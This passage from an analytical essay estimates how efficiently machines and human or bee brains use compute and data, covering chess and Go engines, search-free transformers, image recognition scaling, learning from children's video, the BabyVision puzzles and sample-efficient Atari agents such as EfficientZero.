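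The individual steps are noisy because some came from only 100 games. Matches between versions of one engine also tend to exaggerate rating differences. This would make the slowed engine look weaker than it is, so Stockfish 8 may need even fewer positions than the table suggests.

On these figures, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's rating at about 80,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue examined 36 billion, over 400,000 times as many. This gap is much larger than Hippke's two to three orders of magnitude because Hippke compared Stockfish with the home-computer engines of the 1990s, which were far more efficient than Deep Blue. Deep Blue may also have been stronger than it needed to be.

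### An old engine on new hardware

The opposite experiment was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish, which won all 1,000 games. A rating gap can't be estimated when one side never scores, so he used two versions of Stockfish about eight years apart instead.

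Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, a good home computer became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke therefore concluded that compute explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms explain the rest.

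This probably overstates hardware's share. The public rating list and the team's tests run both versions on equal hardware, so the gaps of 379 and 631 points measure software progress alone. Adding the 189 points from faster computers gives total progress, so hardware's share is 189 out of 568, or 33%, on the public list and 189 out of 820, or 23%, in the team's tests. The share is similar when measured in doublings of compute. The computer is eight times faster, which is three doublings, and the better software needs 32 times less compute, which is five, so hardware accounts for three eighths. Hippke tested only fast games, of about 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in slow ones.

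### Why the order matters

Suppose an old and a new engine have these invented ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2400 | 2900 |
| New engine | 3000 | 3300 |

Total progress is 900 points. If we change the computer first, hardware adds 500 points and software the remaining 400, so hardware's share is 56%. If we change the engine first, software adds 600 points and hardware 300, so hardware's share is 33%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the second improvement is applied to stronger play, where Hippke found that a doubling of compute adds fewer points.

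Measuring software by the compute it saves avoids this problem only if the saving is the same at every scale. The saving may vary because developers tune engines for the computers of their day. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed two matches to detect this. One runs the old engine on old hardware and measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The other runs the new engine on new hardware and measures how much compute the old engine needs to compete. Christiano imagines that the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. The same software progress would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 on old computers and 10,000 on new ones.

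So no single split between hardware and software is correct over a long period. AI Impacts says in its research agenda that small changes in hardware or software can reveal the effect of each, but the estimates become less reliable when extended over large changes.

### Studies of the long run

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected ratings from several lists and found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The evidence was noisy but consistent with better hardware causing about half of this progress. For example, a later version of the engine Rybka was about 200 points stronger on equal hardware than the version that led the field in 2006. When a Swedish rating list moved in 2008 to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, the average engine gained 120 points.

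Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of the head start that a weaker player receives. Doubling the compute added around 100 Elo points, but the gain shrank as programs became stronger. Grace again judged that hardware could account for about half of the progress.

Thompson and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to compute. They gathered data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when compute rose by a factor of 100 million, and found that each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Compute explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings. In Go since 1990, each tenfold increase was associated with a similar gain of 246 points, but compute explained only 49% of the variation.

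These percentages aren't shares of progress, because compute and software improved over the same years. Ratings that rose because of better software would also rise in step with compute, and the analysis would credit compute with both. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineering experiments in which more compute improved performance. These experiments show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for all 73 points. If hardware's share of chess progress has a single value, 88% is better read as an upper limit, and the experiments that vary hardware and software separately put it between a quarter and a half.

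The looser relationship in Go fits its history, in which methods changed greatly. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its search tree by simulating games. It made Go programs much stronger. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, combined this kind of search with neural networks and defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

### Playing without search

If evaluation is good enough, a program can play well without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), DeepMind researchers trained transformers on 10 million games annotated with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish 16. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, picks a move by estimating the value of each option, without search. It reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster strength, though website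 ratings come from a different pool of players and don't translate directly into official ones. Its rating was lower against other programs, possibly because they exploit weaknesses that people don't.

The 270-million-parameter network does not search when it plays, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. This shifts compute from play to training. Smaller networks, with 9 million and 136 million parameters, played worse on every measure.

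Other networks confirm the result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers. It won all five games against a player rated above 2100, using one pass through the network per move. That score alone doesn't establish grandmaster strength, and the evidence for that comes from the Leela team's own tests. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes CF-240M, which can recognise a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. In one such position, it found the only saving move and correctly judged the position a draw.

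### Matching compute for a move

We can estimate the matching compute for a move at world-champion level. Stockfish 8 needs about 2.5e8 operations per move, based on 80,000 positions at 3,000 processor cycles per position. Hippke's first experiment gives a higher estimate of 1.2e10 operations, based on 68 million instructions per second for three minutes. Most of these operations are on whole numbers, but counting each as one FLOP makes little difference here.

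| Player | Thinking time | FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's rating | varies with the computer | 2.5e8 to 1.2e10 |
| BT4 without search | one pass | 2.4e10 |
| 270-million-parameter network | one pass per legal move | 1.5e12 |
| Human, blitz | 5 seconds | 5e15 |
| Human, tournament | 3 minutes | 1.8e17 |

The BT4 figure assumes a standard design, which would give it about 190 million parameters, each used for about two operations on each of the 64 squares. The figure for the DeepMind network assumes about 80 tokens and 35 legal moves per position.

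For Stockfish 8, the efficiency ratio is between about 1.5e7 and 7e8. With the larger matching compute and the lowest estimate for the brain, 1e13 FLOP/s, the ratio is still 150,000. If we also assume that only a thousandth of the brain works on the game, it is 150. The comparison between human and engine ratings could easily be wrong by 200 points, but that would change the matching compute only by a factor of three or four. Efficiency therefore explains the machine's advantage in chess. Even networks that do not search use thousands of times less compute than the brain uses in five seconds.

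Machines first won at Go with far more compute than they had needed for chess. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. IBM gives Deep Blue's speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but that would allow only 57 operations per position and evidently leaves out most of the chess chips' work. If each position took 3,000 operations, Deep Blue performed about 6e11 operations per second and AlphaGo about 4.5e15, slightly above the middle estimate for the brain. So the machine that beat a Go champion in 2016 used about as much compute as a brain, and no one had yet shown that less would be enough. AlphaGo Zero later reached a rating of 5135 on a scale where the best human has about 3800, so a version that only equalled the champion would need less compute.

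### Returns to thinking longer

Blitz gives a player about five seconds per move, 1/36 of the time per move in a tournament game, which is about five halvings. If Stockfish 8 starts near the top human level, at 137,000 positions per move, halving that number five times reduces its rating from 2977 to 1903. Even if Hippke's method doubled the real rating differences, the loss would be more than 500 points.

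Human experts lose much less when they have less time to think. Studies of speed chess (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) and of simultaneous exhibitions, in which one master plays many opponents at once (Gobet and Simon, 1996), both indicate that strict time limits don't impair expert play much. The exhibitions are better evidence, because only the master has to hurry. In an ordinary blitz game both players have less time, so their ratings can stay the same while the quality of play falls.

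Most of a master's strength is therefore available within seconds. The traditional explanation is that masters recognise patterns from experience and find good moves quickly, much as a network does without search. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study with 22 players, from strong amateurs to grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups searched faster than players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions and the pattern-recognition account. Search helps people, especially in complex positions, but they gain much less from each doubling of thinking time than an engine of similar strength does.

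An engine also gains less from each doubling of the positions it searches as it gets stronger. Halving Stockfish 8's search five times, starting from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by only 205 points. Hippke notes that Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained over 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's gain fell below that at around 1 million.

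### Learning the game

The case that machines are efficient is much weaker for learning. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played about 20 million games against itself to reach superhuman strength, and about 44 million to beat Stockfish, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Reaching these levels took four and nine hours, respectively. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000, so AlphaZero needed roughly 300 times as many to become superhuman.

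Unlike AlphaZero, people learn from coaches and from books that distil centuries of games, and they start with a general ability to see and plan. Some of their apparent data efficiency therefore comes from inherited knowledge. But learning from Stockfish's evaluations did not close the gap for DeepMind's search-free network, which still trained on 10 million games.

Another reply is that much human practice happens in the head. A player who replays a lost game or works through variations in bed gains experience that a count of games leaves out. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, answers that imagined games should then count for machines too. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with a real board to learn the rules and had played the other 40 million "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He adds that people pay little attention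 to their senses while playing chess in their heads, so imagined experience partly replaces real experience.

If a player imagines 100 positions every three minutes, 10,000 hours of practice covers 20 million positions, equivalent to 250,000 games of 80 positions each. AlphaZero played 80 times as many games before it became superhuman, not counting the positions it searched. If the player imagines 1,000 positions every three minutes, the factor falls to eight. Unconscious simulation could reduce it further, but nobody has measured that. Imagined play probably explains part of the difference in games, but people still appear more data-efficient.

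The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in data. If AlphaZero's 44 million games had about 100 moves each, with several hundred network evaluations per move and a few billion FLOP per evaluation, the games used around 1e22 FLOP. A human brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would use 3.6e22 FLOP in 10,000 hours. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so we can't tell whether AlphaZero or a human learns with less compute, although AlphaZero ended up far stronger. AlphaZero made up for poor data efficiency by playing games very quickly, which is possible because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with little compute.

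### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models play far worse than dedicated chess programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that, as of April 2026, no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. It describes OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition for AI models in 2025, as the best reasoning model at chess. The older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, designed to continue text, has an estimated rating of about 1700, the level of a decent club player.

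A reasoning model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 5,000 tokens before each move would use about 1e15 FLOP per move. Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of about 1900 by searching 4,300 positions per move, which takes 1.3e7 operations. The language model would therefore use nearly 80 million times as much compute per move.

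## Recognising images

Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision, so recognising images is a fairer test of the brain than long multiplication or chess. If machines do it with less compute than the brain, we can't explain that by saying the brain never evolved for the task.

### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how much compute it would take to match the brain. He chose it because a program could already do its job. He worked out how fast a computer had to run that program, then scaled the speed up to the size of the brain.

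Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes a retina with about 100 million neurons that sends its output to the brain through a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 fibres × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1e9 instructions per second.

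The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's estimate gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This is near the low end of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The result assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina, as Princeton LIPS, a research group, points out in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* It also depends on Moravec's choice to compare volumes, which makes the brain 100,000 times as large as the retina. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would give 1e12 instructions per second. He had scaled by neuron count in earlier work and got 1e13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina differs from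 the rest of the brain. He adds that some newer neural network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers.

We can't use Moravec's figure for the whole brain in an efficiency ratio, just as we can't use Carlsmith's estimate from machine vision. But we can get a rough ratio by combining Moravec's retina figures with the separate estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. If the retina's share of that compute is proportional to its volume, it performs 1e10 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the program. If its share is proportional to its neuron count, it performs 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much. Uncertainty about the whole brain's compute widens the range to between 0.1 and 100,000. The program also only detects edges and motion, so any other work the retina does would lower the ratio.

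### Honeybees and a small network

Honeybees allow a more direct comparison because researchers have tested them on a task that resembles a standard machine learning benchmark. As an intern at Open Philanthropy, Eleni Shor compared bees with a few-shot classifier, which learns to sort images into categories from very few examples. Shor posted the comparison in 2021 under the username guicost.

In the bee experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004), a bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture in the first chamber. From the second chamber it could see four pictures on a far wall, each beside a tube, and the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar solution. The pictures came from four natural categories: star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Over three days of training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to pick the picture identical to the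 sample.

In the most demanding test, the researchers replaced the four choices with new pictures, so the bees could match only by category. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though nobody had trained them to match categories. They did no better when an identical picture was available. Shor suspects that poor eyesight limited them in both cases, since each picture would have looked to a bee like an image of about 20 by 20 pixels.

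For the machine, Shor chose a network by Lee and colleagues (2019) that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images. Given one example from each of five categories, it classified 72.8% of new images correctly. Choosing among five is harder than choosing among four, and Shor estimated that the bees' 60% would correspond to about 55% on the network's task. But the bees' two flower categories looked very similar, so the network's true lead may be smaller than the difference between these scores.

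| | Bee | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, adjusted to five categories | 55% | 72.8% |
| Image size in pixels | about 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
| Compute per second for the task | 4e9 FLOP/s | |
| Time per choice | about 5 seconds | |
| Compute per image | 2e10 FLOP | 2e7 FLOP |

Shor estimated the bee's compute using Carlsmith's method for the human brain. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives a central estimate of 1.3e10 FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of the bee's visual processing and learning, make up about a third of its brain, so Shor counted a third of the total. The five seconds are a guess. For the network, Shor scaled down a published figure for a similar design. Shor's central estimate is that the network needs about 1,000 times less compute than the bee.

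Shor and several readers pointed out ways the comparison is unfair to bees. A bee uses its eyesight to detect movement and judge distance as well as to classify, and its mushroom bodies are not used solely for flower pictures while it chooses a tube. The network only classifies small images. Some bees may also have recognised the right picture but flown elsewhere for another reason, so 60% may understate what they can see.

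The comparison excludes both the network's training and the bee's learning, as a ratio for running compute should. This weakens one reader's objection that it leaves out training, which takes most of a network's compute. The same reader noted that engineers can cut the compute of such networks by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, which favours the machine.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, made what he called a wild guess that correcting for these problems would reduce the factor about 50-fold, from 1,000 to 20. He applied the correction to what the bee result implies about AI systems that could transform the economy. He reasoned that such systems would need some of the generality that a bee has and a small classifier lacks.

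The machine is probably more efficient than the bee at this task, but a factor of 20 is too small to rule out the reverse. With the lowest and highest values for the bee's neurons and synapses, Shor's factor of 1,000 ranges from about 17 to 90,000, and dividing by 50 gives 0.3 to 1,800. The bees also learned from far fewer practice tasks than the network did, though Shor notes that inherited knowledge might explain this.

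### What it costs a person to name a picture

If the whole brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's rough figures for the share of the brain involved imply that a person uses between 3e9 and 1e12 FLOP to recognise an image. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image.

The efficiency ratio is therefore between 3 and 1,000, or between 0.03 and 100,000 with the full range for the brain. The true ratio is probably lower, because the network only sorts pictures into fixed categories, while a person takes in much more at a glance. Even 1,000 is small compared with Stockfish 8's ratio for chess, which is between about 15,000 and 700,000 if we again count only a thousandth of the brain. Arithmetic gives far higher ratios. The brain seems to waste much less of its compute on seeing than on tasks it did not evolve for.

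### How the compute for a given accuracy fell

The matching compute for recognising images has fallen as methods have improved. Researchers have tracked this decline mainly in training compute, using ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They usually report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

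*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the 79.1% accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, while hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

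| Network | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute as AlexNet on each pass through the training data but needed only an eleventh as many passes. ShuffleNet v2 reduced the compute per pass and the number of passes by about the same factor. Its total saving depends on details of the baseline. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, ShuffleNet v2's saving would have been 30-fold.

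The estimated saving from better algorithms also depends on the target accuracy. An old design can reach a low target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms appear to have saved little. The same design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high target, or never reach it, which makes algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to 124 image classifiers and calculated how quickly the required compute halves for different targets. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess.

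| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The lowest target is close to AlexNet's level. The choice of target hardly matters over most of the range, but near the best accuracy of the time it changes the answer tenfold, a problem that also arose with chess.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that progress as a whole halved the required compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is the more recent of the two estimates, but it covers designs only up to 2022 and is weak evidence of the current pace.

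They also divided the credit for improved accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. As in chess, each factor's share depends on the order in which the changes are made, so they averaged over all possible orders, which gives what are called Shapley values. (In the invented chess example, this method gives hardware a share of 44%.) Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-e, compute accounts for the largest share, 41%, followed by algorithms at 34% and data at 25%.

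Nearly all of the algorithmic progress was in using compute more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu found no statistically significant improvement in how well networks used data. This is compatible with the smaller number of passes in Hernandez and Brown's table. Each pass goes through the same images, so a network that needs fewer passes uses less compute but just as many different images.

A comparison with a child's learning compute also suggests that machines don't lack compute. ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, between the 88.0% and 94.9% scored by two trained people. Training ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, took about 1e19 FLOP. If a child's whole brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, the part involved in recognising images would perform between about 5e18 and 1.6e21 FLOP over five years, which puts the network's training near the bottom of the range. But the network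 learned from more than a million labelled photographs, far more than any child gets.

### How much visual experience a machine needs

A fair comparison of data efficiency would require training a network on what a person sees. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) approximates this with 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days of continuous viewing, mostly from cameras that adults and children wore on their heads. About 500 hours came from three young children. Roughly half of the total was films, which were included because people watch them too.

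The networks learned from the video without labels, a method called self-supervised learning. One algorithm trained networks to identify which five-minute episode a frame came from, and another, DINO, trained them to produce matching descriptions of two altered copies of the same frame. Orhan then gave each network 13 labelled ImageNet pictures per category, the number the two human participants had seen, and tested it. Networks trained on all the video reached top-5 accuracies of about 43%. He trained others on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, then extended a line through the results to estimate how much video a network would need to reach 90%, which he took as a lower bound for human accuracy.

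The estimate was about a million years of video for the first algorithm and more than a billion for DINO. These estimates are very unstable because accuracy rises slowly with the logarithm of the data, so a small change in the fitted line changes them enormously. Giving the networks about twice as many labelled pictures cut the estimates to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years, still far longer than a human lifetime. The extra pictures may be fair, since the human participants must have known many of the objects before the experiment.

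Orhan reached a very different conclusion two years later. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, increased the video to 4,971 hours and also varied the size of the network and the resolution of the images. He trained 78 networks with 22 million to 633 million parameters, on images of up to 476 by 476 pixels. They learned by filling in pictures from which he had hidden 80% of the patches. He then fitted the formula

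accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃),

where n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels. Because the three terms multiply, extra video helps more when the network is larger and the images are sharper. A small network with blurry images improves so slowly that video alone would have to make up the whole difference. For the smallest network at low resolution, the new data still gave estimates of 1 million to 100 million years.

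Increasing all three together changes the result:

| | Video | Parameters | Resolution | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Projection, all doubled | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Projection, all quadrupled | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

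Orhan concluded that human-level recognition is possible with 2.3 years of human-like video and no special built-in knowledge. The projection passes 90% only with the larger set of labels, and reaches 83.5% with the number of labels that people received in the experiment. No one had trained the quadrupled network, although extrapolating fourfold is much safer than extrapolating from 54 days to a million years.

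People also recognise distorted or stylised pictures well, with an average top-1 accuracy of 72.3% on the tests Orhan used. He projected that even with a 25-fold increase in everything, to 14.2 years of video, 15.8 billion parameters and images of 2,380 by 2,380 pixels, a model would reach 70.6% with extra labels and 45.0% without them.

Much of the apparent weakness in data efficiency was therefore due to a shortage of compute. A larger network working on sharper images does more computation on each hour of video and learns more from it. The human visual system also has a large network and sharp images. Orhan estimates that the brain devotes about 100 trillion connections to vision and that a retina has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells.

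A machine that learns this way needs a lot of compute to run. The quadrupled network would divide each image into 4,624 patches and use about two operations per parameter on each patch, or 2e13 FLOP per image. That is at least 20 times as much as the relevant part of the brain uses if the whole brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, though on the highest estimates the brain would use more than the network. EfficientNet-B2's advantage over the brain depends on learning from labelled photographs, because the labels let a small network learn exactly which distinctions matter. Developers might still be able to train a small network to copy the large one.

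### Learning from a child's camera

Recordings from children are scarce, especially from any one child. Only about a tenth of the video in Orhan's 2023 study came from children. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) used 194 hours from one child, about a hundredth of what a child sees by the age of four or five. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Vong and colleagues needed only 61 hours from a single child to train a network that learned to connect some words with what they refer to.

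The largest such collection, BabyView, had reached 868 hours from 34 children by 2025. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on it with a method designed to separate what things look like from how they move. The network receives one complete frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what the scene looks like, and the visible patches of the later frame show how things have moved.

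The researchers can then use the trained network to outline objects and estimate distance without giving it labels. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move. Parts that move together belong to the same object. They estimate distance by having the network track points between a left-eye view and a right-eye view.

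At tracking movement and finding objects, the network matched or came close to systems trained with labels, and it judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. On a test of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts objects, the network scored close to 100%. V-JEPA2, another self-supervised network, did too when trained on its usual data, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on the BabyView video.

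The same recordings gave good or poor results depending on the method, so better algorithms can make up for some missing data. But part of the success comes from knowledge the researchers supplied. They decided that objects are things whose parts move together and wrote the procedure for using that idea. An infant would have to inherit the idea or discover it. Aw and colleagues also compared their network mostly with other systems and assumed that people would score near the maximum. Their tests did not include naming objects, the task in Orhan's experiments.

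### Visual tests on which children did better

Large models that process images and text have had far more visual training than any child, yet they do badly at some simple visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 questions that require very little language or knowledge. Some involve finding the line that leads from a cup to a bin, counting the blocks in a pile or choosing the piece that completes a pattern.

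Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On counting blocks in three dimensions, the adults made no mistakes and the best model scored 20.5%.

Groups of twenty children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also answered 20 of the questions. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The exact differences between ages and models are uncertain, because the children all came from one school and answered only 20 questions. But the gap between the models and adults on the full test is too large to be due to chance.

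Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A person follows a tangled line with her eyes, but a model describes it as a series of turns and often switches to the wrong line at a crossing. If this were the only problem, image generators that draw their answers on the picture should do much better. The best of three solved only 18.3% of a modified version of the test, and none solved a single maze. The modified test isn't directly comparable to the original, but its results suggest that the models also have trouble with the shapes themselves.

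A shortage of compute is a possible explanation. The children had 45 minutes for 20 questions, or up to 135 seconds each, in which a brain performs about 1.4e17 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs 2e15 FLOP when it writes 10,000 tokens. But larger models were only slightly better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 235 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 13.1% and 22.2%. Letting the largest one reason before answering added less than three percentage points. Neither change isolates the effect of compute, since large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, but both suggest that larger models and more reasoning would raise scores slowly.

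Even so, scores have risen quickly. By June 2026, the benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats (2026) listed the open model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, almost 19 points above the best score in January but still well below the adults' score. The children answered only the short version, so we can't tell from this score whether a six-year-old would still outscore the model.

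## Learning unfamiliar games and puzzles

People often learn a new video game in minutes, while the first successful game-playing networks needed weeks of play. A new game tests data efficiency more directly than chess or recognising photographs does, because nobody has practised it. Researchers can also change the conditions of learning by letting a machine compute more for each hour of play, giving it human assumptions, or hiding from people the cues those assumptions depend on.

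### Two hours of Atari against 925

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play old Atari video games by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by rewards such as points. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human scores in this research come from professional players who had practiced each game for about two hours.

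To compare results across games, researchers usually calculate

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which gives 0% for random play and 100% for the professional level. On a standard set of 26 games, the deep Q-network's median was 96%. It therefore roughly equalled the professional level on a typical game after 460 times as much play.

Later programs played for even longer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes training runs that grew from 10 billion frames to 100 billion. Playing 100 billion frames at normal speed would take 52.7 years, longer than Atari games had existed at the time.

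The two hours understate human experience, because a professional already knows a lot about video games. They are still a useful limit for machines. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 moves per game, which is also about two hours of play.

### Rehearsing inside a learned model

EfficientZero, a program by Ye and colleagues, was the first to beat the human median within that limit. It builds on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero. AlphaZero can search ahead because it has the exact rules of chess, but MuZero and EfficientZero don't have the rules of the Atari games they play, so they have to learn a model of how each game responds.

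EfficientZero uses one network to turn the latest screens into a compact list of numbers, its internal state. A second network takes this state and a possible action, and predicts the next state. Other networks predict future points and suggest promising actions. Before each move, the program uses these networks to simulate 50 steps, concentrating on the actions that look best. This search usually finds better actions than the networks first suggest. The program then makes a real move, stores what happened, and trains the networks on its stored experience. The networks learn to imitate the search results, which improves the next search.

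With two hours of play, MuZero reached a median of only 23%. Ye and colleagues traced this to three problems and changed the method to deal with each.

MuZero learns its model from points, estimated values and search results, which carry little information about what will happen next in the game. EfficientZero also compares its predicted state with the one it computes from the real next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

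The exact timing of points is also hard to predict. In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but they can't tell on which frame the player will lose the point. EfficientZero predicts the total points over several steps instead of the points at each step.

The last problem is that old recordings show how a weaker version of the program played. EfficientZero uses fewer of the points from older recordings and estimates the rest by running a new search with its current networks.

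| Program, after two hours of play | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without comparing predicted and real states | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting totals | 148% | 55% |
| Without new searches on old recordings | 147% | 84% |

The median summarizes EfficientZero's results better than the mean, because Breakout alone adds 55 percentage points to the mean. EfficientZero scored 414 on that game, where the human score is 30.5.

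All these programs had the same amount of experience, so the differences come from the method. But the method also uses a lot of computation. With its published settings, EfficientZero returns to each real move about 1,600 times during training and nearly always runs a new 50-step search from it. That is roughly 8 billion simulated moves, or 80,000 for every real one. Playing the simulated moves at the speed of the real game would take about 17 years.

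We can estimate compute from the sizes of the networks. Each simulated move takes about 2e7 FLOP, so all the simulated moves together take about 1.6e17 FLOP. Processing screens and updating the networks might raise the total to 5e17 FLOP. A similar estimate for the deep Q-network, using its standard settings, is about 3e16 FLOP.

| Learner | Play per game | Compute while learning | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
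| Deep Q-network | 925 hours | 3e16 FLOP | 96% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 5e17 FLOP | 109% |
| Professional, at 1e15 FLOP/s | 2 hours | 7e18 FLOP | 100% |

Both machine figures could be several times too high or too low. If they are about right, EfficientZero cut the experience needed by a factor of almost 500 and used perhaps 15 times as much compute. Compute rose by much less than experience fell because the better method made each simulated move more useful. Even so, EfficientZero used less compute than the middle estimate for a brain over two hours. That estimate leaves out everything the professional had learnt before.

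A recent program seems to use a similar amount of compute. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% on the same benchmark after about 3.5 hours of training per game on RTX 4090 graphics cards. At full speed, one of these cards would perform about 1e18 FLOP in that time.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks such as controlling simulated robots, where actions vary continuously and a program can't try them all. The program samples a few actions, some that it is already likely to choose and some from a wider spread, then searches among them. It also estimates how good a situation is by averaging over the predicted futures in its search. With 50,000 to 200,000 interactions per task, it beat DreamerV3, another program that learns a model, on 50 of 66 tasks.

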